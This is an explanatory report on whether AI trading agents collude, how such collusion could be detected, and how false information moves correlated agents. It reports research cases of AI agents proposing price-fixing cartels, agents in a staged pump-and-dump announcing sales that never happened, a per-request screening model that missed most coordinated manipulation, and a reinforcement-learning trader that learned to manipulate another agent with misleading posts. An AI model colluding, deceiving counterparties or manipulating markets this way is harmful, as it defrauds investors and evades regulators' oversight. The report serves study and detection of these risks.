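In the earlier ten-agent example, cheating gained an agent $4,500 and cost it $10,000 in every later round. Under the formula, δ must be at least 31%, as before, if the others are certain to detect cheating. It must be at least 47% if they detect half of all cheating, and 82% if they detect a tenth. The formula leaves out false alarms, which would make cooperation even harder. Promises don't raise ρ. Messages would help only if agents used them to share reliable records of their trades.

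### Whether anyone punishes a cheat

As in the dispute over pricing algorithms, high prices alone do not show that agents are policing an agreement. Keppo and colleagues reply that customers lose money either way. That is a fair point about harm, but a trading group has to keep its members from selling early, so it matters whether the others would react to a member who did.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test whether agents punish a rival that cheats on a cartel. They copy a running market, force one agent to cheat for a single round in the copy, and compare what its rival does next in the two versions. If two sellers charge $1.81 and one cuts its price to $1.63, a rival that also goes to $1.63 has matched the whole cut. A smaller response may not be enforcement, because even a seller that only maximises its current profit would match about 30% to 45% of a cut.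 Tran and Yu say that a rival enforces a cartel if it responds more strongly than this and the agent that cheated ends up worse off.

#### What reinforcement learning teaches

Tran and Yu trained small language models, mostly with 0.6 billion parameters, to set prices. They varied the rival each model faced in training, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run of each kind.

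| Rival in training | Profit with a copy of itself | Response to a 10% price cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Close to competitive | None | No clear gain or loss |
| One that copies its last price | 1.50 times competitive | None | Yes |
| One that often undercuts it | 1.49 times competitive | Matches the whole cut | No |

An investigator who looked only at prices and profits could not tell the last two pairs of sellers apart. In one pair, each seller had learned not to provoke a rival that would match its price cuts, but had not learned to match cuts itself. In the other pair, each seller had learned to match cuts because doing so was profitable against a cheating rival in training. When two copies of this seller met, their habit of matching cuts also protected their high prices, although the training had not aimed at that.

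The protection was weak. Only four of nine training runs with the undercutting rival produced pairs that enforced high prices, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. The models never learned on their own to start the costly price war that would have stopped the rival from cheating. The training method makes answers more likely if they earned more than the alternatives the model tried, but the models tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the models learned to use them, but mostly in situations like those where Tran and Yu had forced them.

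Tran and Yu also trained models in a version of the Kyle market that Dou and colleagues used. One model learned to order a quantity equal to the asset's value. Two copies of it earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would. But they were following a fixed rule, since neither reacted when the other cheated, and the model traded the same way when it was alone.

#### What untrained agents do

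Most trading agents that ordinary investors use will probably run on general models not trained for a particular market. Tran and Yu tested 13 such models, some as traders and some as sellers. No trader punished cheating unless instructed to. The traders also earned no more than they would have under competition, so they had no cartel to protect. GPT-5.5 with reasoning traded almost exactly the competitive amount.

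Of nine models that set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating, by matching a 10% price cut in full. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Other models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but did not retaliate.

Talking made little difference to the traders. When Tran and Yu let traders running on Qwen3-8B send one message a round, 79% to 84% of the messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and no trader reacted when another cheated. This test is the closest of these to the ten-agent scheme, and it suggests that agents may find it much easier to agree than to enforce an agreement. But the model is small, and longer negotiations might turn out differently.

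Explicit instructions worked better, and traders told to punish cheating did so when they could see each other's orders. When they saw only the total flow of orders, Qwen3-8B traders raised false alarms, their response to real cheating was too weak to detect, and cheating was profitable. A group of agents on a public exchange would have the same difficulty detecting and punishing cheating.

### Agreement in words and coordination learned by trial

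Ghaemi, in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, argues that language lets agents skip the slow process of learning to signal, and makes a cartel easier to set up, monitor and enforce. The experiments support the claim about speed. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, sellers began to coordinate in the first round. Even without messages, patient sellers in Keppo and colleagues' experiment took an average of only 195 rounds, including the 100 rounds of similar prices that the test required. The Q-learning traders in the previous section needed at least 20 million periods.

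One likely reason is that language models' training data, as Keppo and colleagues point out, include textbook accounts of competition and cartels. A Q-learning program has to learn by trial and error that holding back can raise its profits.

Agents that can write to each other can also agree on things they could hardly learn by trial and error, such as which share to buy, who buys first and at what price to sell. They need not have trained together, so an agent from another vendor could join on the day of the trades.

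The evidence on enforcement suggests the opposite. When a seller in Tran and Yu's pricing market cheated by cutting its price, Q-learning sellers cut theirs 1.3 times as far, and the cheating lost money. The Q-learning sellers had tried every price many times, including the costly ones that language models rarely try. Q-learning programs with about 30 times as much experience as the language models also discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs.

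Q-learning did less well in trading. When there was little noise, traders responded weakly to cheating, and cheating was still profitable. This punishment was less effective than the one Dou and colleagues found, perhaps because Tran and Yu's market has no long-term investors who respond to the price. With more noise, the traders did not respond at all, and high profits came from the same learning bias that Dou and colleagues describe.

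A vendor could combine the two methods by training language models together until they punish cheating, then letting them choose a target by messaging each other. Tran and Yu's results suggest that this would be difficult unless the vendor deliberately forced the punishments into the training.

### What the client's instructions decide

An agent's behavior in a group also depends on how literally it takes its client's instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated share market and gave each agent a role, such as value investor or momentum trader, often in a single sentence. The main version ran for 20 rounds with 20 agents, using GPT-4 or a smaller variant. The agents traded through an order book and explained each decision in writing.

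The agents kept closely to their roles. Those told to be optimistic placed buy orders in 91% of their decisions, while value investors did so in only 2%. Lopez-Lira reports that agents follow their instructions even when this loses money, and do not try to make money unless told to.

Whether a bubble lasts therefore depends on who is in the market. In the main version, the share was worth $28, but the value investors sold at an average of 3.68 times that, so it must often have traded far above its value. The optimistic agents kept buying because their instructions told them to believe in a higher value. In another run, which opened at $56, the price fell to $28 in the first round. A manipulating group would want the market to include many agents whose clients had told them to follow trends or stay optimistic, since those agents might keep buying from the group at inflated prices.

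An agent told to maximise its client's profit has reason to join a group that expects to make money, and the chat experiment suggests it might propose such a group itself. The same instruction also gives it reason to sell before the others. The audit doesn't show whether an agent would keep to the plan or sell early, because Tran and Yu forced agents to cheat and measured how others responded. They didn't measure how often agents choose to break a promise.

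A client could instead tell its agent to hold the shares until the exit signal. Lopez-Lira's findings suggest that the agent would probably obey, even if it expected to lose money by waiting. If all ten clients gave that instruction, the group would need no punishments. But each client would gain by secretly telling its own agent to sell slightly early, so the clients would be tempted to cheat instead of the agents.

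Clients and vendors can also forbid collusion. Keppo and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini, in five runs for each condition. Two patient agents normally charged $2.31, or 57% above the competitive price. When told to avoid collusion, they charged $1.04, barely above their cost of $1. At that price, each would have earned about a tenth of the competitive profit, according to the paper's demand formula.

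An agent that reacts this strongly would not serve its client well. However, the instruction may not fully explain the fall. Two GPT-5-mini agents told to care only about the current round also charged about $1.05, without any ban on collusion, so the model may simply be bad at finding the competitive price. These agents also had no chat channel, so the LessWrong post leaves open whether agents that can talk would obey a firm rule against coordinating prices or look for ways round it.

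### From fixing a price to leaving a bubble

All these results depend on the wording of the prompts. When Tran and Yu multiplied the currency unit by ten, which should make no difference to a seller that understands its market, six of seven tests with open models gave different results relative to the competitive and monopoly prices. The agents seemed to favor particular numbers. This may also explain why Keppo and colleagues' three sellers settled at $2.00, which is their best joint price under the paper's formula but also a round number and exactly twice their cost.

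Results also depend on the model. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents raised prices by more than twice as much as two DeepSeek agents under the same conditions. The auction experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers have since replaced. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a current agent would propose a cartel, though they do show that models from many companies proposed one.

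The markets in these experiments differ more from the ten-agent scheme. The sellers receive new stock every round and can retaliate in the next, while the ten agents would have to buy their shares at rising prices and profit from a single sale. Apart from a staged pump-and-dump among ten agents, covered in the next section, the agents in these experiments were not asked to agree to create a bubble, pay to inflate it and then sell.

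It is also uncertain whether other language-model agents would follow the group by buying as the price rose. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, put language models into a type of market where human traders are known to produce bubbles and crashes. The survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) describes the single-model version, in which 20 copies of one model traded independently for profit. The experiments covered six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Large bubbles did not arise reliably, and the agents' strategies varied less than people's. Henning and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the models being relatively rational. Agents like these might sell to the group as its buying pushed up the price, instead of buying from it at the top.

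## Telling a coordinated scheme from ordinary trading

In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Zelin Li, Yiyun Su and colleagues staged a pump-and-dump among ten language-model agents. They recorded the agents' messages, requests and holdings, so they could follow the scheme from launch to exit, whereas investigators of a real market usually have little more than the trades.

### A token called MOON

All ten agents ran on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but had different instructions and starting money. They traded on a virtual exchange where they could also message each other and create tokens. A "whale" with $500,000 had instructions to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit. The promoter was to buy the token, build enthusiasm for it and sell early. Three retail traders with $10,000 each had instructions to rely on confident claims and rising prices. The model chose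 the wording, the timing and the individual trades.

The researchers did eight runs of 72 cycles each, and every agent took one turn per cycle. In four runs, a second language model screened the agents' financial requests.

In one of the screened runs, the whale created a token called MOON and held 35 million MOON at the end of the first cycle. It privately asked the promoter to talk about "community momentum". In the next cycle, the promoter bought about 950,000 tokens, publicly predicted a three- to fivefold gain with "limited downside", and privately planned to exit in cycle 5. A retail trader bought 1.77 million tokens for about $4,000, citing the promoter's analysis.

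In the third cycle, both organisers announced that they had sold some of their tokens, but the screen had blocked the sales and their holdings had not changed. The retail trader believed the announcements and sold half of its tokens. The whale kept its tokens until cycle 53, when its holding fell to zero.

The retail trader may not have lost anything. Its cash rose by about $4,100 in the cycle when it sold half its tokens, slightly more than it had spent on all of them. The whale's tokens were worth roughly $79,000 at the price the retail trader had paid, but its cash rose by only about $17,000 in the cycle when they left its balance. These figures come from balances at the end of each cycle, so they may include the effects of other trades.

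Li and colleagues do not claim that the scheme caused anyone a loss. They prescribed the roles and gave MOON as an example name, so the run doesn't show that agents would invent such a scheme themselves.

### Requests judged one at a time

The screen checked one agent's requests at a time, using that agent's memory and a few of its recent messages but not the messages of the whole group. It could allow, flag or block a request, and flagged requests still went ahead. Of 5,435 requests, the screen labelled 2,878 as possible misconduct and blocked 503.

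| Suspected conduct | Requests with this label | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump-and-dump | 452 | 207 | 45.8% |
| Exploiting thin liquidity | 509 | 138 | 27.1% |
| Deceptive messages | 156 | 20 | 12.8% |
| Coordinated manipulation | 961 | 108 | 11.2% |
| Wash trading | 745 | 30 | 4.0% |
| Spoofing, or trading ahead of others' orders | 55 | 0 | 0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how much evidence a single request contains. When a token's creator tries to sell it, the request contains much of the evidence. Coordination is a relationship between several agents' messages and trades, so it may not be visible in any one of them.

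The same screen attached the labels and made the decisions, so the percentages are not detection rates. Some of the 961 requests may have been harmless, and the screen may have failed to label others that were part of a scheme.

Two of the researchers separately reviewed all 576 cycles to reconstruct what had happened, without knowing whether the screen had been on. They agreed on 563, and a third researcher settled the rest. The team then linked the records across cycles. It counted conduct as coordination only if there was a plan and more than one agent acted on it. This rule is sensible for finding explicit collusion, but it excludes tacit collusion by definition.

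The screen's effect is uncertain. In a rising market, the whale gained 5.2% and 8.5% in the two runs with the screen, and 28.0% and 65.1% in the two without it. But results also varied widely between runs under the same conditions. The correlation between the agents' rankings in two such runs was never higher than 0.21, and in two cases it was slightly negative. Li and colleagues therefore do not claim that the screen caused the difference.

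### What the US authorities can see

US investigators rely mainly on the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders in shares and listed options. *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a consultation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that exchanges and brokers report when an order originates, where they send it, and whether anyone changes, cancels or fills it. The database links these reports into a history of each order. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

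The trail gives each customer an anonymous number that stays the same across brokers and accounts, so an investigator can spot one person trading through ten accounts in his own name. But ten clients who each have their own agent have ten different numbers, and the investigator can connect them only by their trades. The trail does not show what the agents wrote to one another or which model chose a trade.

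In January 2026, the SEC removed the requirement to report customers' names, addresses and birth years, to reduce privacy risks. Investigators now have to ask brokers for names, usually through an older system called electronic blue sheets. The blue sheets cover completed trades but not orders, and they don't use the audit trail's customer numbers, according to the Financial Information Forum, an industry group. Investigators therefore have to match the two sets of records by other means.

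Large traders must also register for their own identification number, which they give to their brokers. The SEC sets the daily threshold at two million shares or $20 million. The ten agents in the opening example would be far below it.

The trail may also cover too short a period to catch some groups. In March 2026, the SEC allowed the trail's operators to delete data more than three years old, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026). Khwaja and Mian found the Karachi ring using 32 months of trades. Three years of data should be enough to catch a group that trades as often as those brokers did, but perhaps not one that runs a scheme once a year.

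The consolidated audit trail's budget reached $248 million in 2025, against an original estimate of about $56 million a year, but has since been cut. On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take direct control of the trail from the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Firms would report substantially the same information as now, and current reporting continues in the meantime, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. In August, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported that such changes were unlikely before late 2027.

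### Searching for accounts that trade in step

Wang, Zhou and Guan (2011), in *Detecting Collusive Cliques in Futures Markets Based on Trading Behaviors*, developed a way to find colluding groups whose members have no recorded connection. They tested it on almost 1.9 million orders from nine days of trading at the Shanghai Futures Exchange in 2008.

The method counts orders to buy as positive and orders to sell as negative, then adds up each investor's orders within short windows of time:

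V(s) = Σ v(t), for all orders placed during window s,

where v(t) is the signed size of an order placed at time t. The windows allow for small delays between investors who follow the same plan.

In one of the paper's examples, which uses one-minute windows, one investor's totals are +2, −3, +4 and −3 in minutes 0, 3, 8 and 10. Another's are +3, −2, +7 and +2 in minutes 0, 3, 8 and 12. If an investor's total counts as zero in a minute when only the other placed orders, the correlation is 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match.

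A match over so few minutes could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues link two investors on each day that their correlation exceeds a threshold, and keep only the links that recur on enough days. Investors who are still connected, directly or through others, form a suspected group. The exchange piloted a tool based on this method.

Even a strict threshold can produce many false links. The copper data alone cover 19,414 investors, or about 188 million possible pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million passed the threshold by chance, there would be about 188 false links, though the method compares fewer pairs because it excludes investors with few orders.

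Wang and colleagues assumed that ordinary investors' trades were unlikely to be correlated. This was reasonable for people in 2008, but it fails if thousands of customers use agents that run on the same model. The method also can detect only groups whose members trade alike. Wang and colleagues left groups that disguise their trading for later work, arguing that disguise takes too much skill and money to be common, but that argument may be weaker for software.

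Another approach is to examine who trades with whom. *Identifying collusion groups using spectral clustering* (2015) presents a method that links two traders if they have dealt with each other or with the same third trader, then divides this network into closely connected groups. It should work well for a ring like the one in Karachi, whose members passed shares back and forth. But the ten agents buy from and sell to outsiders, so they might never trade with one another. They might be linked through a shared market maker, but so would many unrelated customers.

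In *Needles in a haystack*, Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte (2025) searched 2.9 million reported trades by US corporate insiders for pairs and clusters with coordinated transactions. They note that insider trading is hard to detect partly because there are few labelled cases to learn from. The shortage is greater for colluding trading agents, since there are no confirmed cases.

In *Fraud Detection in Cryptocurrency Markets with Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, Losavio, Persia and colleagues (2026) worked without account records, training models on hourly cryptocurrency data to recognise connections across the market. These models detected anomalous events better than standard machine-learning methods. But hourly totals can show only that something unusual happened, not which accounts were responsible.

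Exchanges and regulators mostly monitor trading data such as orders, prices and volumes. *AIMM* (2025) proposes monitoring social media too. Its system looks for authors who post a lot of very similar material, and for groups of similar posts within the same period. It might have detected the MOON promoter's public claims, but not the private messages that contained the plan.

### Why most alerts would be false

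Suppose that a regulator tests 10,000 groups of accounts, of which 10 are colluding. The test catches 90% of colluding groups and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) It flags 9 of the 10 colluding groups and about 100 of the 9,990 innocent ones. The share of alerts that are real is

(0.9 × 10) / (0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 9,990) = 9 / 109, or about 8%.

An investigator who treated every alert as proof would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. The alerts are still useful because they narrow 10,000 groups to 109. Checking those 109 with a second test, equally accurate and with errors independent of the first test's, would leave about nine groups, eight of them colluding.

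But independence is hard to achieve. Suppose 500 of the innocent groups consist of customers whose agents share a model, and half of these groups trade closely enough in step to fail the test. The regulator would then get about 354 alerts, only 9 of them real cases. Testing the same groups again next month would not help much, because their agents would still share a model and would probably fail again, so the regulator needs a different kind of evidence.

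### Evidence that could separate the three routes

The table gives the results one might expect for a group that has made an agreement, a group that has learned tacit collusion, and a group of correlated agents. These predictions are inferences from the theory and simulations.

| Observation | Agreement | Tacit collusion | Correlated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' messages | A plan, followed by matching trades | No plan | No plan |
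| A member sells early | Possibly threats or exclusion, but often no response | The others trade aggressively for a time, then cooperate again | The others respond as they would to any fall in price |
| The members sell together without news | Other users of the same model do not sell | Other users of the same model do not sell, unless they learned the same strategy | Other users of the same model sell too |
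| One agent gets a different model or different data | The plan can survive if the agent still receives the messages | Cooperation weakens throughout the group | Mainly that agent's trading changes |

Messages are the most direct evidence of an agreement, but investigators have to check them against the trading records. The MOON organisers announced sales that had not taken place, so someone who read only their messages would have wrongly concluded that they had sold. A message log with no visible plan does not rule out collusion, since agents might communicate in ways that a human reader does not recognise.

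Reactions to an early sale are harder to interpret than the table suggests. Dou and colleagues' programs punished each other even when a random order had moved the price. Correlated agents with the same stop-loss would also sell together once the price fell to that level. A punishment is temporary and costs the agents that carry it out some profit, while a stop-loss closes the position. An investigator would need several rounds to see this difference, and a group that ran one scheme would provide only one.

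A lack of punishment does not rule out an agreement either. Tran and Yu's traders proposed acting together but did not react to cheating.

If ten accounts sell just after a company reports bad results, the news is probably the reason. A joint sale without news makes a shared signal more likely, but the accounts may have the same take-profit rule. Comparing them with other users of the same model would help. If a thousand of those users held the share and most sold in the same hour, the model or its data probably explains the sale. If only the ten accounts sold, the investigator has reason to look for a connection between them. This comparison does not work if the vendor itself has coordinated its customers' agents.

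An investigator could also recreate the market with copies of the agents and give one of them a different model or withhold an article from it. Keppo and colleagues did something similar with two sellers, and most of their changes to one seller lowered prices. In a correlated group, the other agents should trade much as before, apart from any effect of the changed agent's trades on the price. Removing the agents' messages would be the most useful test for an agreement. If the agents then stopped buying the same share, they had probably been coordinating through the messages.

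These experiments need the original model, its instructions, its memory and the data it received. They would also need to be repeated many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same situation. The four pairs of runs in the MOON study show that one repetition can establish little.

### Readable logs and learned habits

Agents that communicate in text seem easier to investigate than programs that learn from profit. The case against the MOON organisers rests largely on their messages about promotion and exit, which any reader can understand. A Q-learning program leaves only a table of numbers, with no entry labelled as a threat or a promise.

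Readable text can mislead, however. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, some models wrote about retaliation but did not retaliate, so their text was evidence of what they had considered but poor evidence of how they would act.

Investigators can also test a learned strategy if they can obtain the program. They can switch off a Q-learning trader's learning and run it repeatedly in the same market, which is how Dou and colleagues identified the price triggers. Text is therefore most useful for proving an agreement, and experiments on the software are better for detecting tacit collusion, but an investigator who has only the trades can't use either method.

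Even good logs may have gaps. Li and colleagues built their own exchange, but the records they kept did not confirm that messages had arrived or include the exchange's response to each request. The records also lacked a number linking each request to the resulting change in an account. Li and colleagues could establish that the whale's holding fell to zero during cycle 53, but not that a particular request caused it.

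### Identifiers and activity logs

Chan and colleagues (2024), cited in *Your Agent Says Yes*, propose giving agents identifiers and logging their activity so that investigators can trace an action to the agent that took it.

Each order on a stock exchange could carry an agent's number as well as the customer's. Registering large traders is a partial precedent. If the number also indicated the model's vendor and version, investigators could compare a suspicious group with everyone else who used the same software. They could then quickly resolve many of the false alerts in the example above. However, the number would not reveal a plan, and ten colluding agents from separate vendors would still look unrelated.

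Activity logs could reveal a plan, but they raise a bigger privacy problem. SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, already objects that once a regulator connects a person to a customer number, it can follow that person's trading indefinitely. A log of everything clients tell their agents would be far more intrusive, and the SEC has been reducing the personal information it collects. Its November proposal would leave reporting largely unchanged, so the trail is unlikely to include either agent numbers or message logs.

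Vendors or brokers could instead keep the logs and hand over the relevant parts on request, as brokers already do with customers' names. This would work best for agents that a broker supplies itself. Someone who builds their own agent could delete its records, but a broker that requires agents to use a dedicated account would at least know which orders came from software.

Better records could also protect agents that receive misleading claims. Li and colleagues suggest that these agents need to know where a message came from, what the sender owns and whether it controls the asset. With that information, the retail trader could have seen that the promoter held the token it was recommending, and that neither organiser had made the sales it announced.

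## Agents that react alike, and false information planted to move them

If 200 trading agents buy the same share in the same minute, they may appear to be colluding when they have only reacted to the same false report. Their clients are then victims of whoever wrote it. This is more likely when the agents react similarly and readily act on what they read.

### Why separate agents make the same trade

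Copies of one model tend to weigh facts the same way. Suppose a company reports that its sales rose by 10% while its profit fell by 5%. A hundred human investors would probably disagree about which figure matters more, and some would sell to the others. A hundred agents running on one model may all give more weight to the same figure, and then all try to buy or all try to sell.

Models from different companies can share habits too. *Dissecting AI Trading* found that fourteen leading models behaved much like human investors in a simulated market. It attributes this to the human-written text in their training data. It also found that instructions could change these habits considerably, so a vendor's standard instructions could strengthen or weaken the tendency of thousands of agents to chase a rising price.

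Shared data has a similar effect. If a vendor supplies all its agents with one news feed, an error in the feed reaches every client at once. People also read the same news, but at different times, and many never see it.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* notes that the OECD and other international bodies have warned about correlated models. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) argues that speed and common data make crises faster and more severe. It also points to strategic complementarity, in which an action becomes more attractive to each investor as more others take it. Selling in a falling market is an example, because those who wait get a lower price.

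### How a shared error grows

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a market in which some investors rely on AI. Each of these investors receives an estimate x of an asset's true value v:

x = v + ρη + √(1 − ρ²) · ν

Here η is an error that all the AI systems share, and ν is an error that only one of them makes. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the total error they share.

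Suppose both kinds of error have a standard deviation of $1, so a single estimate is typically wrong by about $1. If the systems share no errors (ρ = 0), the average of 100 estimates is typically wrong by only 10 cents, because the errors largely cancel out. If ρ is 0.6, the average is typically wrong by about 61 cents, and adding more estimates can't bring that below 60 cents.

A shared error therefore moves the price even if nothing happens afterwards. It does more damage if the change in price leads to further changes. Meng and Chen measure this with a coupling r:

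r = φρβ / λ′

φ is the share of investors that rely on AI, and λ′ is the price impact of their orders. β measures how strongly a gap between price and value feeds back into the value itself. For example, a company whose share price falls may have to pay more to borrow, which makes it worth less. AI systems that later retrain on data from the period also learn from the fall they helped to cause.

In the model, this feedback multiplies the largest gaps between price and value by

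M = 1 / (1 − r).

The multiplier adds up the effects of a shock over successive rounds. A shock of $1 causes a further change of r dollars, which causes another of r² dollars, and so on. The total is $2 if r is 0.5 (1 + 0.50 + 0.25 + …) and $5 if r is 0.8 (1 + 0.80 + 0.64 + …). It grows without limit as r approaches 1.

Meng and Chen estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make the worst losses 18% to 54% larger. They base this estimate on quarterly shareholding reports from 10,957 institutional managers from 2013 to 2024. They put φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28.

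These estimates are rough. Meng and Chen infer φ from how similar the managers' portfolios have become, but portfolios can converge for reasons other than AI. They describe β as a reduced-form estimate, which captures a statistical pattern without establishing its cause. The role of λ′ is also debatable. In the model, r rises faster than AI adoption because adoption lowers the price impact of orders. But a low price impact usually indicates a deep market, which one would expect to absorb shocks better.

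One of their tests does support the idea of shared errors. The model predicts that returns at institutions using AI will differ from one another about as much in a crisis as in calm periods, because they make the same mistakes in both. For these institutions, the variance of the differences was 1.08 times as large under stress as in calm periods, which is not a statistically significant increase. For other institutions, it was 1.41 times as large. However, the data are quarterly and cover few crises.

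Without feedback (β = 0), r is zero and the multiplier stays at 1. This is probably roughly true of one small company's share over two weeks, since neither the company's borrowing costs nor the AI models are likely to change much in that time. Meng and Chen model the market as a whole, so applying their model to a single share is an inference.

Followers could provide a faster kind of feedback. Arnold and Brunner's multiplier for good news, a / (a − b), equals 1 / (1 − b/a), so b/a, the strength of the followers' response relative to other traders' resistance, has the same role as r. Agents that all chase rising prices would increase b and make a pump more profitable. Meng and Chen acknowledge that many feedback models produce a multiplier of this form.

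### Identical copies that disagree

The assumption that one model produces one trade fails in some conditions. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, describe in detail the simulated fund in which language-model investors struggled to coordinate. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 must choose between redeeming their share for 1 now and staying until later. If W of the others redeem, an investor who stays receives

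(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) · 2θ,

where θ measures the fund's prospects. The factor of 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, and the investors who stay bear the cost.

When θ is 0.6, an investor who stays receives 1.20 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 do, so the best choice depends on what the others do. Redeeming is best whatever the others do if θ is below 0.5, and staying is best whatever they do if θ is above about 0.77.

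In the basic game, where every investor knew θ, the Q-learning investors had learned after 500,000 rounds of practice to all redeem when θ was below about 0.56 and all stay when it was higher. Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default by having the fund's assets return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return was unchanged, but the Q-learning investors now redeemed together at almost every level of θ, including levels at which staying was clearly better.

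In a shorter summary, Anand and colleagues call this a "lose-lose" outcome and contrast it with the profitable collusion of pricing algorithms. Agents that act in unison therefore do not necessarily benefit from it.

The language-model investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1. The researchers gave them identical instructions and set the randomness of their answers to zero. All the copies redeemed when θ was low and stayed when it was high, with or without default risk. In the middle range, they split. Some copies expected the rest to stay because everyone would gain. Other copies expected the rest to play safe, gave both choices equal odds, or considered only the worst case. Tiny numerical differences between runs led the copies to these different arguments.

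The copies became more consistent when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. They all adopted the same type of rule, redeeming if the estimate was below a threshold. They did not always take the same action, although the summary says they did. In the working paper, when θ was 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed because their estimates fell on both sides of the threshold. A false report that lowered all the estimates would presumably have led more copies to redeem, though the experiment did not test this. The Q-learning investors, given equally inaccurate estimates, also split at some levels of θ, where some kept redeeming while others stayed.

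In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Kazinnik considers language models the safer choice for financial stability but less predictable in their behaviour. *Machine Spirits* (2026) similarly concludes that language-model traders in share markets can produce such varied results that it is hard to know whether a bubble will form.

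The redemption game is simpler than a real market because each language-model investor makes only one decision, with no news to read and no changing price. The game is good evidence that identical agents can disagree when the facts support more than one choice, but it does not show how they would react to a report that seems to leave only one reasonable choice.

### A trader that learned to post

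A trading program can also learn to influence other traders through what it publishes. David Byrd of Bowdoin College tested this in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, using one trader that publishes posts and another that trades on sentiment.

The posting trader learns by reinforcement, and its reward is the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. About every 30 seconds, it observes its own holdings and recent snapshots of the order book, then outputs the number of shares to buy or sell and a number between −1 and 1 that sets the mood of a social media post. The software turns this second number into words such as "neutral" or "extremely negative", and Meta's small language model Llama 3.2 writes a post about the share in that mood. The trader had no instruction to mislead anyone and no information about what the second number did.

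The sentiment trader follows a fixed rule. About once a minute, it samples recent posts, and another language model labels each one positive, neutral or negative and gives a confidence score. The trader adds up the scores for each label and acts on the highest total. For example, two positive posts scoring 0.9 and 0.6 outweigh a negative post scoring 0.95, so the trader buys.

Byrd placed the traders in a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one index fund on five days. The traders' orders entered the same order book and could move the price. Language models filled the social media feed with more than 500,000 posts based on the historical orders, and the posting trader's language model added about 150,000 more.

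In each run, the posting trader practised five times on one hour of trading, and Byrd then measured its profit in that same hour. The table averages the paper's results across the nine securities.

| Test | Posting trader's profit | Sentiment trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Each trading without the other | $518 | $11 |
| Both together, no posts from the posting trader | $533 | −$17 |
| Both together, with its posts | $803 | −$20 |

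The posting trader made 50% more profit when it could post, and its profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that it learned to use its posts to make the sentiment trader buy or sell in ways that helped the posting trader.

The average profit was $270 higher with posting, but results varied so much that this difference is only about 1.4 standard errors if the 180 trials in each test were independent. It could be due to chance, although comparing the same days with and without posts might give a clearer answer.

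The sentiment trader lost only about $2 more, so most of the extra profit must have come from elsewhere, probably from the replayed orders. People placed those orders years ago, so the orders could not change in response to what the program did, as live traders' orders might have.

The profits also come from the same hour of data the trader practised on. When it traded without the sentiment trader, its average profit fell to $20 in a half-hour period later the same day. Byrd did not report a similar test with posts, so it is unclear whether the advantage would last beyond the practice data.

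The trader learned only which mood to request, and the language model wrote the post. In one case, the trader requested a very positive post, and the model wrote that Apple's share price was about to soar and praised a forthcoming iPhone. Another post accused others of a pump-and-dump and mentioned a sale of 10,000 shares that never happened. In a third, the writer claimed to be betting on a fall while waiting for the price to rise.

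These examples do not show what the trader was buying or selling when the posts appeared. Evidence that it had learned a pump-and-dump would need to show it buying shares, praising them and then selling. It might equally have learned to talk the price down before buying. Byrd presented *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025) on this subject at a conference on AI in finance in Singapore that November. "Accidental" fairly describes the original experiment, since the reward depended only on money.

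The experiment suggests how a program could come to promote a share without being instructed to, but it is not evidence of collusion because it involved one manipulator and one follower. The sentiment trader was easy to manipulate because it never learned to ignore misleading posts. Byrd suggests replacing it with a trader that learns, to find out how much manipulation would make that trader stop relying on the feed.

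### False headlines in real markets

On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. According to an estimate that Wang and Saxena cite, the companies in the S&P 500 index lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. The index fell by about 1%, then recovered within minutes as denials spread.

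The $136 billion is the fall in the value of all the shares in the index, most of which nobody sold. Only people who sold near the bottom lost money, and those who bought from them gained.

People hacked the account and wrote the post, and other people denied it. The selling is harder to attribute. Programs that scan news for alarming words could have sold within a fraction of a second. Other programs may have sold only because the price was falling, and market makers may have withdrawn their offers to buy. A person could also have read the one-sentence post and sold within the three minutes. The fall in the index does not show how much each contributed.

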